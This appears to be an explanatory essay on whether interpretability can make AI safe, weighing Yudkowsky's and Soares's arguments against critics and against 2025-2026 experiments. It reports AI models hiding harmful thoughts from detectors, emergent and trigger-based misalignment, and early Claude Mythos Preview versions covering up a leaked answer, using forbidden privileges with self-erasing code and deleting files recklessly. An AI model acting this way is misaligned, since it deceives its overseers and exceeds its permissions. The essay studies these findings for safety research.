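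Some people dismiss interpretability outright, but most of them are not pessimistic alignment researchers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford interpretability researcher Christopher Potts, collects the objections he hears most often. He wrote it in August 2025 for a meeting organized by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He reported that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal".

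Potts discussed six objections and attributed none of them to Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI. Several are close to the opposite of what the pessimists think. Some skeptics say that AI is a branch of engineering, which advances through results and can do without much understanding, whereas Yudkowsky complains that people are building AI without understanding it. Others say that interpretability has not improved AI models, or that any improvements will not last because simple systems with more computing power always win in the end, whereas Soares worried that interpretability would improve the models too much. The objection that the best models can never be explained in a useful way is a little closer to item 33 of Yudkowsky's list, but Yudkowsky denied that anything on the list was impossible in principle. Another objection is that interpretability is by definition only analysis, which Potts dismisses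 as too narrow a definition.

Potts ended with what he called his "hardest-hitting item", the objection that interpretability is not helping to make AI safe. He largely accepted it. He thought the gains in safety had come mostly from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively in 2025. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's internal workings. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioral tests in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to fail eventually.

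This assessment of the results so far is at least as harsh as the one Yudkowsky and Soares gave the following month. Yet Potts called interpretability "one of my very favorite research areas of all time". He also advised his colleagues to spread their efforts beyond AI safety, whereas Yudkowsky wanted brilliant young physicists to join the field for the sake of safety.

### What the summaries get wrong

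The table sets the main summaries of Yudkowsky and Soares beside what they had written or said.

| Author | Date | Words | Comparison with the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | 2023 | "to Eliezer, none of this is useful" | Wrong if taken literally; turns "too slow" and "not enough" into "useless" |
| ShardPhoenix | 2023 | "literally no idea" | Right to call the phrase an exaggeration; wrong to treat it as ignoring the research |
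| The first reply to ShardPhoenix | 2023 | "the not knowing is why interpretability research is necessary" | Fair |
| Noosphere89 | 2023 or later | "don't need to be perfect to work", said to be a truth they miss | Wrong; Yudkowsky had disclaimed perfection |
| Pope | 2023 | "an entirely new paradigm to even begin" | Mostly fair, but drops a "maybe" |
| Barnett and colleagues | November 2025 | "no room for partial solutions" | Fair about surviving a superintelligence; misleading about the worth of earlier work |
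| lc | April 2026 | "maximally pessimistic about all possible technical approaches" | Nearly right about the chance of success; silent on value |

The most common error is to say these researchers thought interpretability was no help, when they thought it was not enough. The error is easy to make because in everyday life the two often amount to the same thing. But incomplete research can still help, because later research can build on it. Yudkowsky and Soares also thought that warning signs found through interpretability might persuade people to stop developing more powerful AI.

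People who summarize "too late" as "useless" leave out the implied condition that interpretability could help if it moved faster. It is accurate to say that Yudkowsky thinks interpretability will not arrive in time, but inaccurate to say that he thinks people should not bother with it, because he proposed prizes to speed the work up.

Critics in the dispute over "no idea" made a different error by taking a claim about present knowledge as a claim about the research. Yudkowsky is partly to blame, because he kept using an absolute phrase after researchers had made it false. Critics can fairly object to the phrase without concluding that he ignores or despises the work.

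Of these critics and commentators, only Ngo outright attributed to Yudkowsky anything like the view that interpretability is "worthless", and he did so in a parenthetical remark while arguing about something else. The long critiques by Pope, by Barnett and colleagues, and by lc don't attribute this view to him, though readers might most expect to find it there. The list and the book drew many other responses, so harsher summaries may well exist, and people probably say such things more freely in conversation than in writing.

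Readers could also make the opposite mistake of treating praise for interpretability researchers as confidence in their field. The defender in the "no idea" dispute avoided this, mentioning the praise for Olah only to show that Yudkowsky knew and respected the work, then arguing that people still understood almost nothing about large models. Peter Park came closer to this mistake in 2022, when he questioned Yudkowsky's praise of Olah. But both men thought interpretability was moving too slowly, so they disagreed less than readers of Park's post might think.

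Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability was at most a fiftieth of the way to where it needed to be. Their warmer language in 2025 makes it easier to conclude wrongly that they had come to expect it to work, since someone could quote "We are fans of this field", or the line about heroes, as evidence. The proposal of prizes is just as easy to misread, because checkable results make a field a good one to fund without making success likely.

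### Why readers take the harsher meaning

Yudkowsky's presentation made it easy to read him harshly. In the introduction to *AGI Ruin*, he called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and said he was not particularly happy with it. He also assumed that readers already knew the basics. People who had followed him for years knew how he defined dignity and that he had praised Olah. But lc recalled that for many younger readers far from the San Francisco Bay Area, the list was the first place they saw all the arguments for doom together.

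In the list, Yudkowsky also tends to claim that a limit exists without specifying it. lc complained that the argument relies heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". On interpretability, lc was sure that Yudkowsky had somewhere named a level of understanding he expects researchers never to reach, and would have preferred to grade that prediction. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had set up a public forecast on a related question in 2022. But few readers of the list will look for the forecast, and without a threshold they may naturally assume he thinks no amount of progress would count.

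Interviews have also caused confusion. On Bankless, Yudkowsky contrasted current AI with a system that "gets smarter as you run it". Pope objected that current models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 does not get smarter while people are using it. Pope was surprised, since he had read a great deal of Yudkowsky's writing, but he acknowledged that the explanation fitted some of it. Pope badly misread the remark even though he had transcribed the interview himself, so a casual listener can hardly be expected to work out what Yudkowsky thinks of interpretability from a phrase about inscrutable matrices.

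Exaggerated claims about interpretability gave the pessimists some reason to be blunt. In a later review of his own post, Segerie quoted Casper's account of the reaction to reported progress with sparse autoencoders. According to Casper, a claim that interpretability would soon be solved and make models safe spread widely online, and at least one policy memo called advocates of AI safety silly because it had already been solved. "No idea" is a memorable reply to such claims and fits easily into an interview, but it would be more accurate to say that researchers understand a few mechanisms in some models and cannot yet tell whether a large model is planning something harmful.

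## Whether seeing a harmful plan shows how to prevent one

Yudkowsky and most of his critics agree that people would want to know if an AI was planning to kill them. They disagree about what developers could do with that knowledge. Yudkowsky's answer in item 26 of *AGI Ruin* takes up only two sentences, and it is easier to judge with the steps written out:

1. Researchers have a detector that reads the thoughts of a medium-strength AI, one still too weak to kill everyone.
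2. The detector correctly reports that this AI has a harmful plan.
3. The report does not tell anyone how to build a stronger AI without such a plan.
4. Even if the developers who see the report stop, others carry on and build the stronger AI.
5. A stronger AI with such a plan kills everyone.

Detection alone therefore does not prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky grants the first two steps for the sake of argument, so his conclusion does not depend on how well current detectors work. He does not state the last step in item 26, but he argues for it at length elsewhere in the list.

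The third step has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, detecting a harmful plan does not show developers how to design an AI without one. Hardly anyone disputes this. On the broad reading, developers also could not use a detector to arrive at a safer design by changing the AI and testing it again, as carmakers do with crash tests, at least not before somebody built the stronger AI. Yudkowsky needs the broad reading to conclude that everyone would still die, and most of the replies to him are attempts to show that it is false.

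### Training until the alarm stops

The most obvious use of a detector of harmful thoughts is to train the AI until the detector no longer flags any. Yudkowsky warned in item 27 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that this rewards the AI for hiding harmful thoughts as well as for no longer having them.

Suppose a model has 100 harmful thoughts during testing and the detector flags 80 of them. The developers penalize the model for every flag until the flags stop. If training replaces 40 of the flagged thoughts with harmless ones and disguises the other 40, the model still has 60 harmful thoughts, because the detector missed 20 to begin with. More generally, if training disguises a share *s* of the flagged thoughts, 20 + 80*s* harmful thoughts remain.

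| What training does to the 80 flagged thoughts | Harmful thoughts left | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces all 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Replaces 40, disguises 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Disguises all 80 | 100 | 0 |

The detector shows zero in every row, so the developers cannot tell which row describes their model. In the middle row, the model has improved, with 40 fewer harmful thoughts than before. But the developers used to see four fifths of its harmful thoughts and now see none.

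Whether this training leaves people worse off depends on what the developers would have done without it. If they would have released the model despite 80 flags, they are now releasing a somewhat better one. If 80 flags would have made them abandon the model, the training has led them to release one with 60 hidden harmful thoughts. The improvement would matter much less for a superintelligence, because a single successful plan is enough to kill everyone.

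How many of the thoughts end up hidden depends on whether the model can more easily learn to think differently or to fool the detector. Yudkowsky gave no proportions, and item 27 does not imply that most of them will be hidden.

### Throwing the model away

Developers could also leave the detector out of training. They would test each finished model, discard any that failed and train a new one in a different way, much as Olah hoped auditors would do. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this gives very different results from training against the detector, although it may look like a slower version of the same mistake because developers using either method keep going until a model passes. He was answering the view that developers who detect a misaligned AI can only pause or train against the detector. He agrees that a pause is implausible,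 and he considers training against the detector doomed.

In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, of which only 10 percent work. They have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. If they try the ideas at random 1,000 times, they get 100 aligned models, of which 90 pass, and 900 misaligned ones, of which 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, up from 10 percent before the test.

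Suppose the developers train against the test instead. MacDermott assumes that a small change in weights would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that change, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 percent.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who says the phrase in French on the next corner, and whoever sees the poster first looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it.

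Even a 50 percent chance of alignment would be alarming for a machine that could kill everyone, though Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept it. A second test as good as the first would raise the chance to 90 percent, provided that it made its mistakes independently. But only 18 percent of the models in the example pass even one test, so the developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that did, and discard the rest.

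MacDermott concedes that his numbers may be too hopeful. If 1 percent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has only a 2 percent chance of being aligned. One reader pointed out that the ideas on the list may well succeed or fail together, since alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. MacDermott agreed that his method matters most when some ideas work and others do not.

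The pessimists think no idea on the list works for a superintelligence. In that case, every model the company tests is misaligned, but one in ten still passes by luck. A company that kept trying would release a dangerous AI after about ten attempts on average, unless it stopped because of the earlier failures.

Developers are also likely to look at which models did best on the test and try something similar, which brings back some of the pressure to fool it. MacDermott admits this, but notes that machine-learning researchers routinely keep some tests out of training and that models overfit to them far less. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, objects to a strict division between training and testing because ordinary training already rewards many things that go along with alignment. It favors using some measures in training and holding others in reserve.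 That still gives developers a reason to keep at least one good detector out of training.

### Will a clean model stay clean?

Yudkowsky also doubts that finding no harmful plan in a medium-strength model would save anyone. In items 12 to 14 of the list, he argues that some problems first appear in a highly intelligent AI and that others come back after an early fix. An AI that could not possibly overpower its programmers has no reason to form a serious plan to do so. He writes that it would first weigh the option "for real" when it fully expected to win. Researchers could train the AI to behave well in a toy version of the situation, but he expects this to produce a patchwork of local fixes that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence. If he is right, a clean result at medium strength is weak evidence about the next model.

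Paul Christiano published the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's list in June 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often moves from that claim to the much stronger one that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. He also sees no need for a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training and testing an AI as its intelligence gradually increases.

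Christiano was particularly unimpressed by item 13, where Yudkowsky uses an AI that deceives its programmers as an example of a problem that appears late and conceals others. Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception in advance. He thought everyone would die if they failed to solve it, whatever the other problems were, but that solving it would let them go on to study the rest. On this view, a detector helps with repair because researchers can use it to see which of their attempts failed.

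The pessimists answer that researchers will often misread the results, because a detector may find nothing either when the problem is gone or when the model is evading detection. Someone raised this objection when researchers from Redwood Research proposed improving their methods by repeated attempts, and the person who had made the proposal agreed that it would require constant suspicion of one's own success. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* recommends trying several plausible ways of removing the problem and keeping whichever scores best on the detector. Its author says in a comment that this is probably better than training directly against the detector, Redwood Research's other option, but that it also makes the detector less reliable, perhaps much less.

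Detecting an escape attempt is also more useful if researchers can reliably reproduce it, because they can then change something and see whether the attempts stop. If they see it once and can't reproduce it, they can contain that AI but have little to learn from. Item 26 describes a single report about a single system, which is the case where researchers learn least from detection.

Yudkowsky still disagrees with Christiano. In a later comment, he wrote that people could not solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that their good behavior would carry over to dangerous ones. He did not expect a clever theory to solve it either. He wanted humanity to back off and make people more intelligent before continuing.

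### Changing the goal directly

Besides letting researchers read the inside of an AI, interpretability might let them rewrite it, which even Segerie found promising. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes finding the part of an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a different goal. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

He makes two assumptions. One is that the AI ends up with an internal concept of something that people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. The other is that it develops a general-purpose search process, a kind of planner that works for any goal one gives it. Researchers would then take three steps:

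1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Connect the search process to the concept, so that the AI plans for what its user intends and no longer for whatever it was pursuing before.

Wentworth expects that in practice researchers would probably have to express the goal in the AI's internal language and repeat the procedure during training, before a badly aimed AI became dangerous.

If retargeting the search worked, nobody would have to train an AI to want the right thing and hope the training had succeeded. Researchers would have the method for shaping an AI's inner properties that Yudkowsky said in item 17 was missing. This would also be a far greater achievement than the detector in item 26, because beyond recognizing a harmful plan, researchers would have to know how the AI makes plans and represents its goals.

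Wentworth himself said that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Researchers would still have to choose the right goal, and a slight miss would mean "game over". The AI might also come to understand the world in new terms as it learned more, and the concept they had chosen might no longer apply. Yudkowsky raises similar objections. In item 33 he doubts that an AI's concepts will translate well into human ones. In item 24 he considers two broad kinds of goal. The first is to make the AI want exactly what humanity would want on reflection, which he thinks is too complicated to get right the first time. The second is to make it accept correction, which he thinks conflicts with the way any capable planner reasons, since an AI cannot finish its task once people switch it off.

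Other researchers doubted that there would be a search process to retarget. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah argued that a model cannot search through every possible plan. It may generate ten plans and choose the best, but then most of its intelligence has gone into generating those ten, and changing how it chooses among them would have little effect. Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts that only help it win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the shortcuts would be useless and it would play the new game badly.

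Wentworth replied that many shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to a target is a useful guide wherever the target is. He also thought people have something like a retargetable search process. As evidence, he listed tasks an acquaintance had taken on at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and dealing with neighbors who complained about a party. Shah came to think Wentworth's design was plausible for some AIs, but still expected real ones to rely more on habits suited to their training.

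The two also differed about what to do with imperfect tools. Shah preferred schemes that still work with crude ones. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one might point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can read the rest of the opponent's thoughts. Wentworth's method needs far better tools before it works at all, but *The Plan* (2025) still ends with retargeting the search. Before that, he wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that interpretability works reliably.

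Wentworth's proposal shows that someone can accept that detecting a plan is not enough and, for that reason, want much more interpretability research. Neither the proposal nor the objections to it show whether the broad reading of item 26 is true.

### Could proof make people stop?

The fourth, political step in the argument would be false if the report of a harmful plan persuaded all the developers to stop. Yudkowsky allowed for this in item 4. He wrote that powerful developers who hold back together only postpone the deadline, "unless computer hardware and computer software progress are both brought to complete severe halts" worldwide. He and Soares now campaign for something like that worldwide halt.

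Christiano thought an aligned AI could reduce the danger partly by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous an unaligned one would be. But he saw a good chance that the response would be "totally unproductive" even with a consensus about the risk, and he said a policy of not building powerful AI would be difficult and require international cooperation. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to a challenge like this at about even, but he lowered that estimate because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

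Soares (2022) drew the same lesson from the pandemic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. A "warning shot" is an alarming event that does not kill everyone. COVID-19 was one for biological risks, but Soares argued that governments had still not done what they would need to do to handle a future catastrophe. One reader thought public support for pandemic preparedness should be easy to win and asked whether anyone was organizing it. Another knew of nobody doing so "really seriously". The poor response may therefore show only what happens when few people are ready to use a warning.

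A warning based on an AI's internals would probably be less persuasive than a pandemic. The author at Redwood Research thinks that evidence from interpretability tools alone is unlikely to bring about drastic action, even if the method is well supported. If a tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, but people cannot see why even after an explanation, the author does not expect them to shut down a valuable product. To convince many people, the evidence will have to include behavior they can understand. The author still sees several uses for a detector that convinces only specialists. It could help researchers find a situation in which the AI visibly does something terrible. Staff who trust it could take more precautions with that AI. Companies might also have promised in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to act if the detector went off.

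Even bad behavior may not persuade everyone. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted the writer Gwern, who said after the Sydney affair of 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who wants to carry on can call the incident a minor bug. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* was more hopeful, and thought that catching a model taking steps to get around its security would be an adequate warning if those steps only made sense as an attempt to escape. The contributor did not claim that people were likely to catch a model doing this.

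*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption of no useful warning before the catastrophe now looks weaker, yet almost nobody is planning for such a warning. If so, the value of a detector depends partly on political work that people can do before it finds a harmful plan.

### Is Yudkowsky too pessimistic about the research?

Besides disputing the steps of the argument, Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" about interpretability in general, both about how much researchers could come to understand and about what they could do with that understanding. He also described Yudkowsky as mostly ignorant of the state of the field. He agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too optimistic, and wrote that he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had claimed only moderate confidence.

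Christiano thought the mistake was typical of Yudkowsky, who in his view moves too easily from showing that a technique does not immediately solve a problem to "pessimism about the helpfulness of research on that technique". One of his examples was Yudkowsky's objection to using interpretability tools in training. Christiano argued that anyone who wants to show that a line of research will fail has to consider every version of it that future researchers might choose, starting with the best existing proposals. Yudkowsky had readily assumed that a future AI would find some way to cause trouble, but had not assumed that people would find a way to prevent it.

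This is a fair objection to the broad reading. In item 27, Yudkowsky showed what is wrong with one way of using a detector, but he did not consider a detector that developers reserve for testing. However, Christiano warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and the pessimists could reply that people can correct their mistakes only while the AI is weak.

Christiano also comes closer than most informed critics to saying that Yudkowsky thought interpretability research was useless, because he describes Yudkowsky as pessimistic about its "helpfulness", which is a stronger claim than saying he doubted it would succeed. Christiano was right if he meant that Yudkowsky expected little help from it, but Yudkowsky's praise for Olah contradicts him if he meant none. Both men recommend maximizing the log odds of success when things look hopeless, so they agree on how to value small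 contributions.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on Yudkowsky's list, speaking for themselves, not the company. Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika (2022), later included the survey in a collection called *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The team's short label for item 26 was "Interpretability is insufficient".

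Some respondents explained their ratings in comments. The table counts the ratings in the comments on items 25 to 27, so it does not cover all eight people.

| Item | The team's label | Ratings in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Real interpretability is out of reach | 1 agree, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
| 26 | Interpretability is insufficient | 4 mostly agree |
| 27 | Selecting for undetectability | 1 agree, 1 mostly agree, 1 not sure |

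None of these comments disagreed outright, but several people who mostly agreed thought Yudkowsky had left something out. On item 26, one respondent hoped that developers could use interpretability to supervise an AI during training and so avoid ever producing the medium-strength system with the harmful plan. Another thought Yudkowsky's tone hid how much would change if researchers proved that an existing prototype was trying to kill people. A third agreed with the literal statement but not with any suggestion that the ability to see such a plan would be less than extremely useful.

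The label for item 25 is harsher than the item itself, where Yudkowsky wrote only that people had no idea at the time. One respondent made the same point, calling the item misleading because people might well do better later. Another objection was that item 27 treats it as certain that training produces a deceptive model, when it might equally produce an aligned one. The objection is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had written that training partly does both.

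The team noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied. Although the team mostly agreed that interpretability is insufficient, the possible consequences they listed for their own work included expanding their interpretability research and testing how often models actually learn to evade detection.

### Nanda's doubts

By 2025 Neel Nanda, one of the field's leading researchers, was saying much the same. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he wrote that he had once thought interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable, but had changed his mind. He suggested that this standard might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he now expected no existing line of research to reach it for superintelligence. In the summary he called interpretability worth investing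 in, but "not the one thing that will save us".

In Yudkowsky's item 26, the detector works and people die anyway, but Nanda doubts that it will ever work well enough. Networks store overlapping concepts, the best tools introduce errors of their own, and researchers who find no deception cannot be sure they didn't miss it. One reader suggested that people who understood 99.9 percent of a model could also repair it by running only that part, which would leave out anything that might be hiding in the rest. Someone replied that the best explanations so far covered perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

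Nanda's conclusion for superintelligence is nearly as grim as Yudkowsky's. He sees three choices: don't build it, rely on less powerful AIs to discover better safety methods first, or deploy it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". But he also cares about the AIs that come before superintelligence, which could be dangerous and which imperfect methods could make safer. Because interpretability tends to fail for different reasons than tests of behavior, using both makes deception harder and riskier for an AI. Interpretability would probably not be his first choice, since he considers reading a model's written reasoning an easier gain.

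Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organization 80,000 Hours (*Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*), reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. Nanda had meanwhile become "a big convert to probes", the simplest tools. In the same interview, he said he did not want people to give up on the field or drastically cut investment in it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to problems on which it can check its progress with today's models.

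### How much the argument proves

If all five steps are true, detection alone will not prevent a catastrophe. To show that detection is worthless, Yudkowsky would also have to show that it never improves the chances of anything else that might help. A detector could let developers choose the better of two training methods, give researchers failures to study, or persuade a hesitant government to act. All of these will probably fail if the pessimists are right about how hard alignment is, but Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on dignity shows that he did not put their chance of success at zero.

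Item 26 also covers only one use of interpretability, which is detecting harmful plans. Researchers who want to change an AI's goals, or to run only the parts of it that they understand, are trying to gain the knowledge that Yudkowsky says detection does not provide. He may be right that they will not succeed in time, but he needs other arguments to show this.

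## What followed when researchers found harmful tendencies inside models

On the broad reading of Yudkowsky's item 26, people who see a harmful plan inside an AI could not use that knowledge to build a safer AI in time. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers looked for bad tendencies inside much weaker models and tried to change them. Some also checked how well this worked.

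In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, several teams searched a model for a flaw that colleagues had planted. Amodei's example of such a flaw is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. The exercise is weaker evidence about repairing flaws than it may sound. Amodei writes that it gave Anthropic practice in finding and addressing them, but he describes only the finding. The teams also knew the model had a flaw, and people who plant a flaw know which training to undo.

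### The toxic persona

OpenAI's researchers went further in studying a fault that nobody had intended. Others had discovered that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little more) on computer code with security holes, it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using about 6,000 examples for each. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

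To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after the extra training. They ran the original and retrained models on the same 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. Then they "steered" with each one, adding its direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model became malicious, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations to see whether they behaved normally again. Ten features had strong effects in both tests. The strongest normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm.

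The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, some of them nasty. Training it on bad advice strengthens the nasty characters, because they are likely to give bad advice, and this also brings out the rest of their personalities.

Subtracting the toxic persona made the retrained models less malicious, so in this case researchers found a cause inside the model and could act on it directly. But training on good examples also worked. After 35 steps of training on secure code, which took 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives both figures), only 0.1 percent of the model's answers were malicious, a single ambiguous answer. After the same amount of training on correct health advice, 0.5 percent were malicious.

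Anyone who had noticed the malicious answers could have tried this second repair without an autoencoder. The feature was more useful as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. Such answers appeared only when a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. A developer watching the feature could have cleaned up the data before any appeared. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the main test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

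*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar signs in several other models. After fine-tuning on bad data, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions grew more active in all of them.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehavior looked like and could produce it at will. The extra training was also short, so little else had changed inside the model.

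### Repairs that may only hide the problem

In OpenAI's own tests on a wider set of questions, the retraining made every kind of misbehavior less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly stop the bad behavior from spreading, without undoing what the first round of training taught.

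*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It covers three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, fine-tuning the model afterward on helpful, honest and harmless answers (much as OpenAI's researchers did), and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting openly asks for the bad behavior during training, so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. Each remedy could make a model appear aligned on standard tests. But when a prompt contained the right cue, the model was as broadly misaligned as one trained without the remedy, and the researchers found it hard to predict which cues would do this.

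The remedies reduced how often the models misbehaved overall, but they also left developers with models that seem safer than they are. Yudkowsky warned of this result in item 27, though he was writing about training against a detector, which these remedies did not involve. Researchers who have trained against a detector have found that a model can learn to keep misbehaving in ways the detector misses.

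Repairing a model with Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, does require examining its internals. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers start with a plain-language description of a character trait, then take the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. Developers can monitor the resulting direction for signs of the trait or subtract it while the model is running.

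Trainers can also add the vector for a trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning that trait. If the new training data would push a model toward flattery, adding the flattery vector lets the model fit the data without changing its weights in that direction. When the trainers remove the vector afterward, the model should flatter no more than it did before. The trainers need to find the direction before they can do this.

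It is less clear whether persona vectors remove a trait permanently. Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle, in that trainers ask for the bad behavior in the prompt so that the model does not have to learn it. After that training, a cue could still trigger the behavior. Persona vectors may do better, but researchers would have to look for hidden triggers to find out.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successor

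In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave a model harmful tendencies and then tried to remove them. In 2026, Anthropic used the same kinds of tools on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was preparing for use, and described the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

During training, Anthropic monitored features associated with deception, cheating, unsafe behavior and distress. Software flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in 99 percent of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training exercise had left it without the tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, while a feature linked to guilt over wrongdoing was active. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic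 worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

Anthropic writes that it sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but in its account of the monitoring it does not say how many. It never used the features as a training signal. This is close to what MacDermott recommends, because Anthropic used the detector to find faults in the training and did not reward the model for fooling it.

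Early versions of the model occasionally tried to hide what they had done. One was told not to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but a search that was accidentally too broad revealed the answer anyway. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and deliberately widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. Another version found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and made the code erase itself afterward. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but an activation verbalizer applied to the model's internal state at that moment described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

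Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version. It does not explain why they disappeared, so its account leaves unclear whether the internal readings helped.

Anthropic's researchers also investigated a more common problem, in which the model took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and had the model continue them many times while they changed its activations. When they added persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "analytical", the model deliberated more and did less damage. Vectors for being peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect.

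Anthropic's results show the risk in trying to fix such a model by turning down whichever features are active when it misbehaves. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe code was active while the model searched for login credentials it had no right to use. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model went back to ordinary methods. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognized the danger and refused to continue. The feature apparently represents both the risky idea and the fact that it is bad, so removing it might leave a model less able to notice when it is doing something wrong. Segerie had made a related point in 2023, when he argued that a feature is not dangerous by itself.

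The features were also little help in explaining why training had made some bad behaviors more common. Their effects on behavior often changed during training. Anthropic had more luck with a plain text search of the training data for telltale phrases and commands. The search sometimes turned up examples in which training had rewarded very similar behavior, and these were among the best clues about what to repair.

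Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate that it is aware of overstepping while it does so. Anthropic released the model despite these findings, and although it was slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview on tests of behavior.

Interpretability also helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its own tests. In audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, and most of those turns didn't mention it. Another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In ordinary use inside the company, about 0.3 percent of turns showed such signs, or seven out of roughly 2,700. When researchers took an early version of the model and suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, it misbehaved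 moderately more, mainly by helping people with harmful requests. It still misbehaved less than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did without any such change. Developers who looked only at the model's answers would have thought it somewhat safer than it was.

The cases from OpenAI and Anthropic count against the idea that detection never helps with repair. A feature can reveal bad training data before a model's behavior does, and a persona vector can keep an unwanted trait from developing. These cases are weaker evidence against the argument Yudkowsky and Soares made in 2025, which was about an AI whose reasons for turning on its operators go deeper than temperament. The toxic persona was very shallow, since a few thousand examples produced it and at most a couple of hundred nearly removed it. The recklessness of the Mythos models is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because it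 can help a model finish its task, and training rewards models for finishing tasks. It has also been harder to remove, as they would expect, though one such case does not prove their theory.

None of these models was much more capable than people, so the researchers could read the answers before and after a repair and recognize an improvement. Yudkowsky does not think people could do the same with a superintelligence, and no experiment on a weaker model can show whether he is right.

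### Whether anyone stopped

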